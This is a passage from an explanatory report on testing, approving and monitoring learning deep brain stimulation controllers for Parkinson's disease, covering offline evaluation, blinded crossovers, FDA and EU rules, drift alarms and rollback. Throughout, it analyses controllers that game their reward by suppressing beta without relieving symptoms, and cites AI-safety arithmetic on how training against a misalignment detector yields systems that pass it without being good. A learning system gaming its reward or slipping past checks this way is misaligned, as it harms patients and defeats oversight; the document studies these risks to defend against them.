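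One of the six controllers always used the lowest amplitude allowed, 40% of the maximum in patient 0 and 60% in the others. It may well be the bad controller, although the paper doesn't label it. Saving energy probably doesn't explain the bad controller's high reward. In patients 1 to 3, energy use could change the reward by at most 24 points in a ten-minute session, and the bad controller beat the third-best by 43 to 62. Either it also kept beta below the threshold more often, or its sessions were shorter and accumulated fewer penalties. The published totals don't show which, so they don't demonstrate tampering. The result does show that a controller can earn a good reward in a real patient while doing badly on the outcomes that matter.

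### Predicting outcomes before trying a controller

Clinicians would rather not find this out by trying every controller on the patient. Offline policy evaluation estimates how well a new controller would do from recordings made with other controllers. The classic method, importance sampling, gives more weight to the sessions that the new controller would have been likely to produce:

$$\hat G = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} G_i \prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

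Here $G_i$ is the result of session $i$, $\pi$ is the new controller and $\mu$ is the one that made the recording. Each fraction is the new controller's probability of choosing the recorded action divided by the old controller's. The product becomes unstable in long sessions. If the new controller is 5% more likely to make each of 300 recorded choices, that session gets a weight of more than two million and outweighs the rest.

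In the original trial, Gao and colleagues built a simulated patient instead. They fitted a model to each patient's recordings that carries a compact summary of the session from one step to the next. Given that summary and the next choice of current, the model predicts the next beta reading and reward. At the end of the session it predicts a combined score for grasping, rating and tremor. The team ran each new controller against the model many times and averaged

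$$G = C_2\,\text{grasp} + C_3\,\text{rating} - C_4\,\text{tremor} + \sum_t \gamma^t r_t$$

where $r_t$ is the ordinary reward and $\gamma$ is a factor just below 1 that discounts later rewards. The three weights were 10 for most patients. One extra point on the patient's rating therefore counted about as much as keeping beta below the threshold for another ten choices, or 20 seconds. The purpose was to decide which controllers to test at the next visit. The model generally ranked six controllers per patient more accurately than two older methods did.

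The follow-up predicts only the human outcomes. Its method spreads each session's final outcome back over the two-second steps, giving similar credit to similar moments, and then applies an existing method such as importance sampling. The correlation between the controllers' predicted and actual rankings ranged from 0.66 to 0.90. That is good enough to help decide which controllers to try first, although clinicians had already screened out those that looked risky or ineffective.

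Because these predictions are learned from recordings, they are unreliable for stimulation that nobody has tried. A model fitted only to patterns like A would probably predict fast grasping under pattern B too. It also can't predict a side effect or a change in the illness that begins after the recordings end. And because the prediction is computed partly from beta, it is not an independent outcome, even when the outcome it predicts is independent.

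### Choosing an independent outcome

The first requirement is a sensor that the pulses can't disturb, such as the watch and the hand sensor at Duke. But a separate sensor isn't enough if it measures the same brain activity. Scalp electrodes could confirm that beta had really fallen, but pulses that suppress beta without relieving slowness might lower the scalp reading too. Grasping is a better check because the score improves only if the hand moves faster, whatever happens to beta.

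Trials should include some outcomes that can reveal harm. *Adaptive deep brain stimulation as advanced Parkinson's disease treatment (ADAPT study)*, the protocol for a trial separate from ADAPT-PD, includes tests of speech and impulsivity as well as movement. The gait trial's crossover used ratings of stiffness for this purpose. Tu (2026), reviewing the safety of implanted brain-computer interfaces, argues that no single test can establish long-term safety and that clinicians need to interpret several kinds of evidence together over time.

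Expectation can distort an outcome, so neither the patient nor the assessor should know which controller is running. The patients in *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson’s disease* did know. Their well-being improved significantly, but their ratings of movement showed only a trend toward improvement. The device may have helped in ways other than movement, but expectation could produce the same pattern. *Effects of Unilateral Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease* describes a stricter design, in which neither the patients nor the trained assessors knew which of two brain targets was receiving stimulation.

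Blinding is harder when patients can feel the difference between controllers. In two of the Duke patients, tremor returned within seconds at low amplitude, so they could probably guess when the current was low. Investigators can ask patients at the end which controller they think they had. If most guess correctly, their ratings should be given less weight.

The measurement also has to last long enough. *Chronic adaptive versus conventional deep brain stimulation in Parkinson’s disease* reports a blinded crossover trial in 15 patients. Adaptive and conventional DBS improved movement equally after one day of each in hospital. After two weeks of each at home, 80% of patients had benefited more from adaptive DBS. The home phase used a diary instead of a clinical examination, so the longer duration may not be the only reason the results differed.

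Harm can also be slow to appear. Mathiopoulou and colleagues note that involuntary movements sometimes appear only after minutes or hours of strong stimulation, and in the brain-stimulation experiment on healthy volunteers the largest effect came half an hour after training. Honkanen, Korpela and colleagues (2021), in *Reappearance of Symptoms after GPi‐DBS Discontinuation in Cervical Dystonia*, say that the benefit of stimulation for cervical dystonia, which twists the neck, can keep growing for months. How long a test should last therefore depends on the illness. Cui, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *At home monitoring of chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson’s disease*, describe research on long-term use of adaptive DBS at home as still limited.

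### Switching off and switching back

A period without stimulation shows how much treatment there was to lose, but the result depends on when someone takes the measurement.

*Unravelling delayed therapy escape after thalamic deep brain stimulation for essential tremor* followed 12 people whose benefit from DBS had faded. Their tremor rebounded when the device was turned off, and by 72 hours it had eased but was still worse than with stimulation on. Measuring tremor immediately after turning the device off would therefore have overestimated its benefit. A short break can also lead to an underestimate. *Deep Brain Stimulation in Early-Stage Parkinson’s Disease* describes patients who stopped their drugs and any stimulation for a week at a time. For most, symptoms worsened gradually throughout the week, so a test after a few hours would have missed part of the loss. Patients completed every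 break during the two-year trial, but one patient found the breaks emotionally difficult, and they would be harder to justify in people with advanced disease.

A withdrawal test stops the device once, whereas in a crossover each patient tries every controller in a random order and serves as their own comparison. This suits Parkinson's disease, which varies greatly from person to person, but the effect of one period can carry over into the next. To address this, the ADAPT protocol starts half of the patients without stimulation, so their baseline contains no leftover effect from an earlier test condition. A quarter start on adaptive DBS and the remaining quarter on continuous DBS.

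A fair test compares adaptive DBS with fully optimized conventional settings, which many earlier studies did not do, according to *Proceedings of the 12th annual deep brain stimulation think tank*. A reviewer should also check who dropped out. According to *Sensing data and methodology from the Adaptive DBS Algorithm for Personalized Therapy*, participants left ADAPT-PD if artefact or a weak signal prevented reliable sensing, or if neither adaptive mode suited them. The high success rates in *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* therefore provide little information about the people for whom adaptive DBS worked worst.

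### An invented crossover

Suppose one patient alternates for four weeks between their usual setting and a learned controller, without knowing which is on, and then has a supervised day with the stimulator off. The figures are averages of repeated tests.

| Period | Setting | Time with beta below threshold | Grasps in 10 seconds | Time with tremor | Patient's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | Usual | 60% | 21 | 10% | 7 |
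| Week 2 | Learned | 85% | 17 | 11% | 8 |
| Week 3 | Learned | 86% | 16 | 10% | 8 |
| Week 4 | Usual | 61% | 21 | 9% | 7 |
| One day | Off | 20% | 12 | 35% | 4 |

The controller improved the signal it was rewarded for, but the patient's hand slowed by about a fifth. Grasping recovered in week 4, so steady worsening of the illness can't explain the loss. The day without stimulation confirms that the grasp test responds to treatment. The reviewer should conclude that the controller made slowness worse, and that low beta is not evidence of benefit under this kind of stimulation. The controller should not go forward as a treatment for slowness.

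The table doesn't show how the controller lowered beta. It could have disturbed the recording or suppressed a rhythm that doesn't matter for this patient, and the tests for telling these apart come next. The rating may be higher because the learned controller caused fewer side effects or because it lifted the patient's mood. While the patient is on the usual setting, someone should show them their grasp results and ask whether they would choose that setting or the learned controller.

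If grasping had stayed at 21, the extra suppression of beta would have achieved nothing, but the controller might still be worth having if it saved energy. If grasping had improved while beta stayed the same, the controller would have helped in a way that its reward doesn't measure. That would be a reason to change the reward and keep treating the patient.

### Can stimulation change the rating too?

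Stimulation can affect patients' ratings by changing their mood or motivation. *Personalised Advanced Therapies in Parkinson's Disease* cites a meta-analysis of 48 studies, mostly with about a year of follow-up, which suggested that depression and anxiety ease after subthalamic DBS while apathy increases. A patient whose mood has improved may rate the same movement more highly, and an apathetic patient may stop caring that it has got worse. Apathy could also affect the grasp test, which asks people to move as fast as they can, because an apathetic patient may not try as hard.

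Because elation might raise the patient's rating, the rating shouldn't be relied on alone, particularly in the Duke follow-up, where it made up half of the outcome. It is still useful, because less depression is a benefit in itself and only the patient can say whether a trade between speed and side effects was worth it. It helps to use several measures that mood would affect differently. Elation might also increase the effort put into grasping, but it has no obvious way of reducing the tremor measured by a watch, and a relative may notice a change in character that the patient doesn't.

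### Adding the outcome to the reward

Grasping is a good measure, but it stops being an independent check if the controller is rewarded for it. A March 2025 post on the Alignment Forum (a site for AI safety research), *validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, works through the arithmetic for AI systems, and the same arithmetic applies to controllers.

Suppose that 10 of every 100 candidate controllers help the patient, and that a test passes 9 of those 10 and 9 of the 90 that don't help. If designers use the test only at the end, to discard controllers that fail, half of those that pass are helpful. Now suppose they train on the test instead, and that every unhelpful controller needs only a small change to pass it. Training will tend to make that change, so nearly all of the controllers will pass, and only about 10% of those that pass will be helpful.

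A reply on the same forum, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, points out that training on a measure may also raise the share of good candidates. What matters is the product

$$\text{odds of helping after a pass} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{helps})}{P(\text{pass}\mid\text{doesn't help})}$$

If rewarding grasp speed made 60 of every 100 controllers helpful, then 60% of those that passed a grasp test would be helpful even if the test had become useless. That is better than the 50% achieved with the old reward and a good test. Such an improvement seems plausible for stimulators, because a reward based on movement is much closer to the goal than one based on beta. It is sensible to train on one outcome and hold back another for testing. If the held-back test is as accurate as the one in the example, 93% of the controllers that pass will be helpful.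 This assumes that training on grasping hasn't also taught the controllers to pass the second test, so the two measures should have as little in common as possible.

### How often can designers look?

An outcome that is not part of the reward can still lose its independence if it is used to select controllers. At Duke, the team retrained the controllers that had performed best at the last visit and chose what to test next using a score that included all three outcomes. The same outcomes were therefore used both to select controllers and to evaluate them. This selection pressure is far weaker than that of training, which adjusts a controller to its reward thousands of times. Testing two to four controllers at each monthly visit would mean 24 to 48 controllers in a year.

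Some of the resulting error comes from luck. If 24 controllers are equally good and each average rating has a standard error of half a point, the top one will look about a point better than it is. Testing the winner again in new sessions removes this advantage, but doesn't help if the measure itself is misleading. If some settings raise the rating by making people elated, repeated selection on the rating will favour those settings. They will also score well when retested, so detecting them requires a different measure.

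Even dealing with luck is expensive. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) considers collecting a new test set for every candidate. For $T$ candidates, an outcome scored from 0 to 1, a tolerable error of $\varepsilon$ and an overall chance of failure of $\delta$, each one needs about

$$n = \frac{\ln(2T/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

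measurements. With 24 controllers, an error of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, that is 344 sessions per controller. At ten minutes each, the whole comparison would take nearly 1,400 hours. The formula assumes the worst about how much results vary, so a real trial could manage with fewer, but not with the handful that a monthly visit allows.

Recordings save effort because designers can evaluate every new controller on the same ones. But each result influences what they try next, so they gradually fit their designs to the quirks of those recordings. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) offers a way to reuse held-back data safely, based partly on limiting how much any single record can affect an answer. According to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), the number of questions such methods can answer correctly grows only with the square of the number of records. They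 can therefore answer many questions from a database of millions of records, but are probably of little use for one patient with 40 sessions.

*The Generic Holdout* also suggests keeping a second, small set of data for the final statistics. The equivalent for a stimulator is an outcome that nobody on the design team sees until they have stopped changing the controller. They should write down the measure, the margin and the length of the test beforehand, and then look at the result once. If the controller fails, they will know how it fell short on that measure, so they will need a new measure for their next attempt.

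## Approving, monitoring and stopping a learning stimulator

A controller that passes its final test still needs approval before it can run. The evidence covers only the tested version, in patients as they were at the time. Someone has to decide which later changes are acceptable, watch for unplanned changes, and be able to stop the device safely.

### What a US maker has to show

In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell an implant. FDA's main advice on closed-loop devices in general, including automatic insulin pumps, is the non-binding *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023). FDA notes that implants such as neurostimulators may raise further questions, particularly about long-term use, and asks makers to discuss machine learning with the agency case by case.

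FDA recommends that makers diagram the control loop and describe every automatic mode, every fallback mode and every setting a user can change. Makers should consider limiting how much energy the device delivers, at any moment and in total, and how fast that amount can change. The device should log mode changes and interventions by clinicians. If the controller uses machine learning, the maker should also describe the model, how it was trained, and the data used to train and test it.

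The advice about sensors is the most relevant to tampering. Often a device cannot directly measure what it is supposed to control. FDA gives the example of oxygen treatment for newborns, where the goal is the right oxygen level in arterial blood but the device relies on a pulse oximeter. The maker should establish how closely the reading matches the true value, and under what conditions it no longer does.

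For a stimulator, the value of this advice depends on what the maker says the device controls. If the maker says it controls slowness of movement, the maker has to show how well beta tracks slowness. If the maker says it controls beta itself, showing that the electrode measures beta accurately is enough, and the invented pattern B, which can lower real beta without relieving the symptom, would raise no objection at this stage. The maker must also show that the device achieves its intended purpose, but a clinical trial would expose B only if the controller used B during the trial.

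FDA also warns that automation can hide a patient's decline. If a device keeps a vital sign steady by delivering more and more treatment, the alarm on that vital sign may never sound. FDA therefore recommends showing users the current and past doses. An alarm on beta power has the same weakness when the controller is designed solely to keep beta power low.

### Updates without a new review

Since December 2022, US law has let makers get approval for future changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. According to FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a plan for a device that uses AI should have three parts:

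1. **A description of the changes.** Each must be specific and testable, and must keep the device within its intended use.
2. **A protocol.** This covers how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it against criteria fixed beforehand and release the update.
3. **An impact assessment.** This weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination.

The current version, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), has the same three parts. In the webinar *Final Guidance* (2025), FDA staff explain that a plan is optional. A maker without one can submit each significant change separately.

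A maker can release an update without a new review if the plan describes the update and the maker follows the protocol. If the update fails its test and the maker cannot resolve the failure, the maker records the failure and does not release the update. In one of FDA's hypothetical examples, a maker retrains software that recommends ventilator settings for a particular group of patients, as planned, but judges the result against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol. That update needs a new submission. By the same reasoning, a maker that promised to test each new stimulation policy on grasping speed would need a new submission to test on beta power instead, even if beta power is easier to collect.

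A policy that never stops learning keeps updating itself, which means it keeps changing the rule the controller follows. Raising the current when beta rises is not an update, because the controller is only following its existing rule. FDA calls automatic changes to a model "continuous learning" and is willing to consider plans that include them, even if the changes differ from patient to patient. It suggests that makers set limits on what can change automatically, and it encourages makers of implants to discuss their plans early.

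If a policy rewrote itself every few seconds, nobody could test each new version before the patient received it. One solution is to keep the implant's policy fixed while it collects recordings. A computer then trains a new policy on them, which replaces the old one only after passing its tests. Another solution is to let the device adjust one or two numbers within a narrow range, such as moving the beta threshold by up to 10%, after the clinic has tested both ends of the range and several points between. This would not work for a neural network with thousands of adjustable weights, which could produce far more pulse sequences than anyone could test.

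The essay *Superintelligence, Superintimate* proposes an approved range of voltages, frequencies and pulse widths, with a clinical review whenever the controller goes outside it. This would limit injury but not tampering. The essay also states that the FDA requires makers to specify which parts of a learning algorithm may update on their own, but the FDA only recommends this, as part of an optional plan.

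### European law and UNESCO

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has applied since May 2021. It puts active implants in the highest risk class, so an independent body must assess a stimulator before sale and approve later changes that could affect its safety or performance.

The EU's AI Act will add duties for high-risk AI. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* reports that these duties now start on 2 August 2028 for medical devices, a year later than planned. The law that delayed them took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The European Parliament also narrowed the definition of a "safety component", which helps determine whether AI inside a product counts as high-risk. A program that sets a brain stimulator's current would very probably still qualify.

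Article 14 will require that the people overseeing a system be able to interrupt it so that it halts in a safe state. Article 15 will require developers of systems that keep learning after sale to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. This risk comes close to describing a stimulator whose pulses distort the recordings it learns from, but Article 15 less clearly covers pulses that actually lower beta without helping the patient. The Act also has a counterpart to FDA's plans, since changes the maker specified at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

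The Act's ban on harmful manipulation has applied since February 2025. It is unlikely to affect a therapeutic stimulator used with consent, because the Act's preamble allows for lawful medical treatment.

UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It covers devices that alter neural activity as well as those that record it, and it emphasizes informed consent, mental privacy and freedom of thought. It is not binding, so any enforceable duty would have to come from national law.

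None of these documents names reward tampering or specifically requires a maker to check whether a controller can raise its score without helping the patient. A reviewer can still ask for that check under the general duty to identify hazards.

### Monitoring for drift

*Superintelligence, Superintimate* describes the risk that a learning controller will gradually and silently move away from its validated behaviour once the device is running. The patient's illness, medication and electrode can also change.

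The clinic should therefore track the signal and an independent outcome separately, because in a combined index an improvement in beta can cancel out a loss of movement. It should also compare both with a fixed baseline from the time of approval. If grasping speed falls by 1% a week and the software compares each week with the average of the previous four, the measured drop will never exceed about 2.5%, although the patient loses around 40% of that speed in a year.

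To make rollback possible, the maker has to save every version of the controller. Each saved version needs to include the reward formula, thresholds, signal filters and safety limits as well as the model's weights, because old weights may behave differently with new filters. FDA suggests that makers consider, among other questions, whether they have criteria or a plan for returning devices to a previous version.

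Alarms cover only what somebody chose to measure, so the clinic also needs to examine the patient on fixed dates. Giving each approval an expiry date would be sensible. If nobody had reviewed the patient by then, the device would stop adapting and return to the clinician's fixed settings.

### An invented alarm

Tu proposes four steps for responding to new findings in people with implanted brain-computer interfaces: confirming the finding, attributing it to a cause, escalating it and recording the outcome. The framework still needs testing at several centres, but the steps also suit a stimulator alarm.

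Suppose that, over a patient's first eight weeks, beta is below its threshold 70% of the time and the patient manages 20 grasps in 10 seconds. The weekly figures have standard deviations of 4 percentage points and 0.8 grasps. With $s$ for the beta figure and $g$ for grasps, the software calculates the gap between them each week:

$$D = \frac{s-70}{4}-\frac{g-20}{0.8}$$

It raises an alarm when $D$ is above 3 for two weeks in a row.

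| Week | Time with beta below threshold | Grasps in 10 seconds | Gap $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 71% | 19.8 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 75% | 19.2 | 2.3 |
| 11 | 78% | 18.4 | 4.0 |
| 12 | 80% | 18.0 | 5.0 |

The alarm sounds at the end of week 12. If the two measures varied independently and followed normal distributions, chance alone would trigger it about once in 67 patient-years. False alarms would be more common in practice, because a cold can slow someone down for two weeks. The gap also stays near zero if both measures get worse together, so grasping needs a separate alarm.

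The device immediately stops learning but keeps stimulating with its current policy. The clinic confirms that the patient is well and has taken the usual medication, and that the motion sensor works. The patient completes 18 grasps in a supervised test, so the decline is real.

Staff see in the log that version 7 of the policy replaced version 6 at the start of week 10. They alternate between the two without telling the patient which is running, and wait an hour before each test. The patient manages 20 grasps on version 6 and 18 on version 7, and a repeat of the comparison gives the same result. Version 7 is therefore the likely cause.

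The clinician restores version 6 and tells the maker, who checks whether other patients' controllers have made a similar change. The maker also keeps the version 7 recordings out of ordinary training, because their low beta would count as success and could train the next version to behave the same way. The clinic retests the patient after a week and again after a month, and records the results.

If grasping had stayed at 18 on version 6, the cause might have been the illness, the lead or a lasting change in the brain. Rolling back the software can't undo what months of stimulation may have done to the tissue. The clinician would then return to fixed settings and reassess the treatment.

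### Who can stop it

Stopping may mean freezing the learning, returning to fixed settings or switching off the current. Freezing the learning carries almost no risk, so the patient, the clinician and the software should all be able to do it. The patient should also be able to return to the fixed settings at any time without giving a reason. A control that increases stimulation needs tighter limits, because one woman with a thalamic electrode sometimes stimulated herself all day.

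A clinician can examine the logs, but usually not at the moment something goes wrong. The FDA lists over-trust, less careful monitoring and loss of skill among the hazards of automation. A clinician who has not set a stimulator by hand for years may struggle to take over.

Tesink, Douglas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Closed-Loop Neurotechnologies, Agency and Mental Interference* that doctors and patients may be able to turn a device off but not know when they should. They may learn what it has done only after it has affected the patient's mind. Tesink and colleagues also doubt that a device could get a doctor's approval before acting, since a burst meant to stop a seizure can't wait. That is true of a single burst, but a change to the policy that chooses the bursts can usually wait a day for approval.

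Automatic fallback is the fastest safeguard. In one FDA example, a drug-delivery device loses its sensor, continues at a preset rate and notifies the user of the reason. But fallback responds only to faults that someone has defined, and pattern B would not trigger a rule that checks only for high beta.

### When stopping does harm

Sudden loss of stimulation can be dangerous. In people with advanced Parkinson's disease who have had DBS for years, the loss occasionally causes severe rigidity, fever and confusion, and some have died. In people with dystonia, it can cause severe, continuous muscle contractions. Some people with OCD have become deeply depressed, even suicidal, after their stimulation stopped. These emergencies are uncommon, but they can happen without anyone deciding to stop treatment, for example when a battery runs down.

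Returning to fixed stimulation avoids most of this risk. If treatment has to end, the clinic can usually reduce the current in stages, adjust the patient's drugs and watch for symptoms to return. If the stimulation is causing a seizure, it has to stop at once. The plan should specify who decides, whom the patient can call at night and how quickly the clinic can replace a failed battery. Before surgery, patients need to know about withdrawal, because they are less free to leave treatment if stopping is dangerous.

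### When stimulation changes the wish to stop

Stimulation can make patients elated and unwilling to give it up, or so apathetic that they never use the control. It can also cause distress that makes them want to stop a treatment they would otherwise value. A request to stop is easier to handle than a wish to continue when other evidence suggests harm, because the clinic can return to the usual settings immediately and discuss the decision later.

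Before the controller starts, the patient could write an advance instruction such as "If my grasping falls by 10% for two weeks, or my partner thinks my character has changed, return me to my usual settings even if I object." The controller cannot influence a decision made before it was switched on, but depression may have shaped that decision. Whether a doctor may follow the instruction over the patient's present objection also depends on local law.

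The alternative is to ask the patient again with the stimulation off. By then they know what the treatment is like and can change their mind for good reasons. But their illness may distort the answer if it returns, and withdrawal may be unsafe. If the patient already has a satisfactory fixed setting, it is usually better to ask while the device is on that setting than while it is off.

The advance instruction can authorize a temporary return to the usual settings, perhaps for a week, after which the patient can look at the results and decide what happens next. This lets the earlier decision interrupt the controller's influence without binding the patient permanently. But if even the usual settings alter the patient's mood, there may be no neutral state in which to ask the patient.

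### Is the device part of the person?

Tesink and colleagues imagine a woman who consents to a learning implant for depression. Her doctors expect it to act on the serotonin system, as her earlier drugs did, but after several months it starts stimulating reward circuits that use dopamine. This averts a depressive episode but makes her euphoric, impulsive and less able to control herself. Tesink and colleagues compare the device to a surgeon who has permission to remove a cyst but also performs a second, non-urgent operation. On this view, consent to an adaptive device does not cover everything the device might do.

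Whether the *device* has violated her rights over her own mind depends partly on whether it is separate from her. If it is a separate agent, it can interfere with her mind as another person could. This assumes that it is a moral agent. Tesink and colleagues adopt a minimal standard, which any system meets if it acts autonomously, interactively and adaptively. Philosophers who think moral agency requires consciousness would reject that standard.

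The device might instead be part of her. It may help produce so many of her thoughts and actions that nobody can separate its contribution from hers, much as people act on unconscious processes in their own brains. People ordinarily hold rights only against others, so in that case the euphoria would violate her rights no more than an unwanted memory would.

A hybrid view treats the woman and the device as separate at some times and as one agent at others. Her rights would then apply only when they act separately, and it may be impossible to tell when that is. Shared action also seems to require each party to know what the other intends, and she cannot know this if the device's decisions are opaque.

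The answer also affects other people's responsibility. If the device is a separate wrongdoer, a doctor who knowingly leaves it running may be complicit. If it is part of the patient, the doctor can't be complicit with it but could still be negligent.

An awkward result of treating the device as part of the person is that her claim against it would weaken the more it shaped her wishes. Tesink and colleagues also think it less plausible to blame the designer, whose control shrinks as the device learns. That seems too generous if the designer chose a reward that euphoria could raise. The designer decided what the device would search for, though not which pulses it used, and could have tested before anyone received the implant whether euphoria raised the score.
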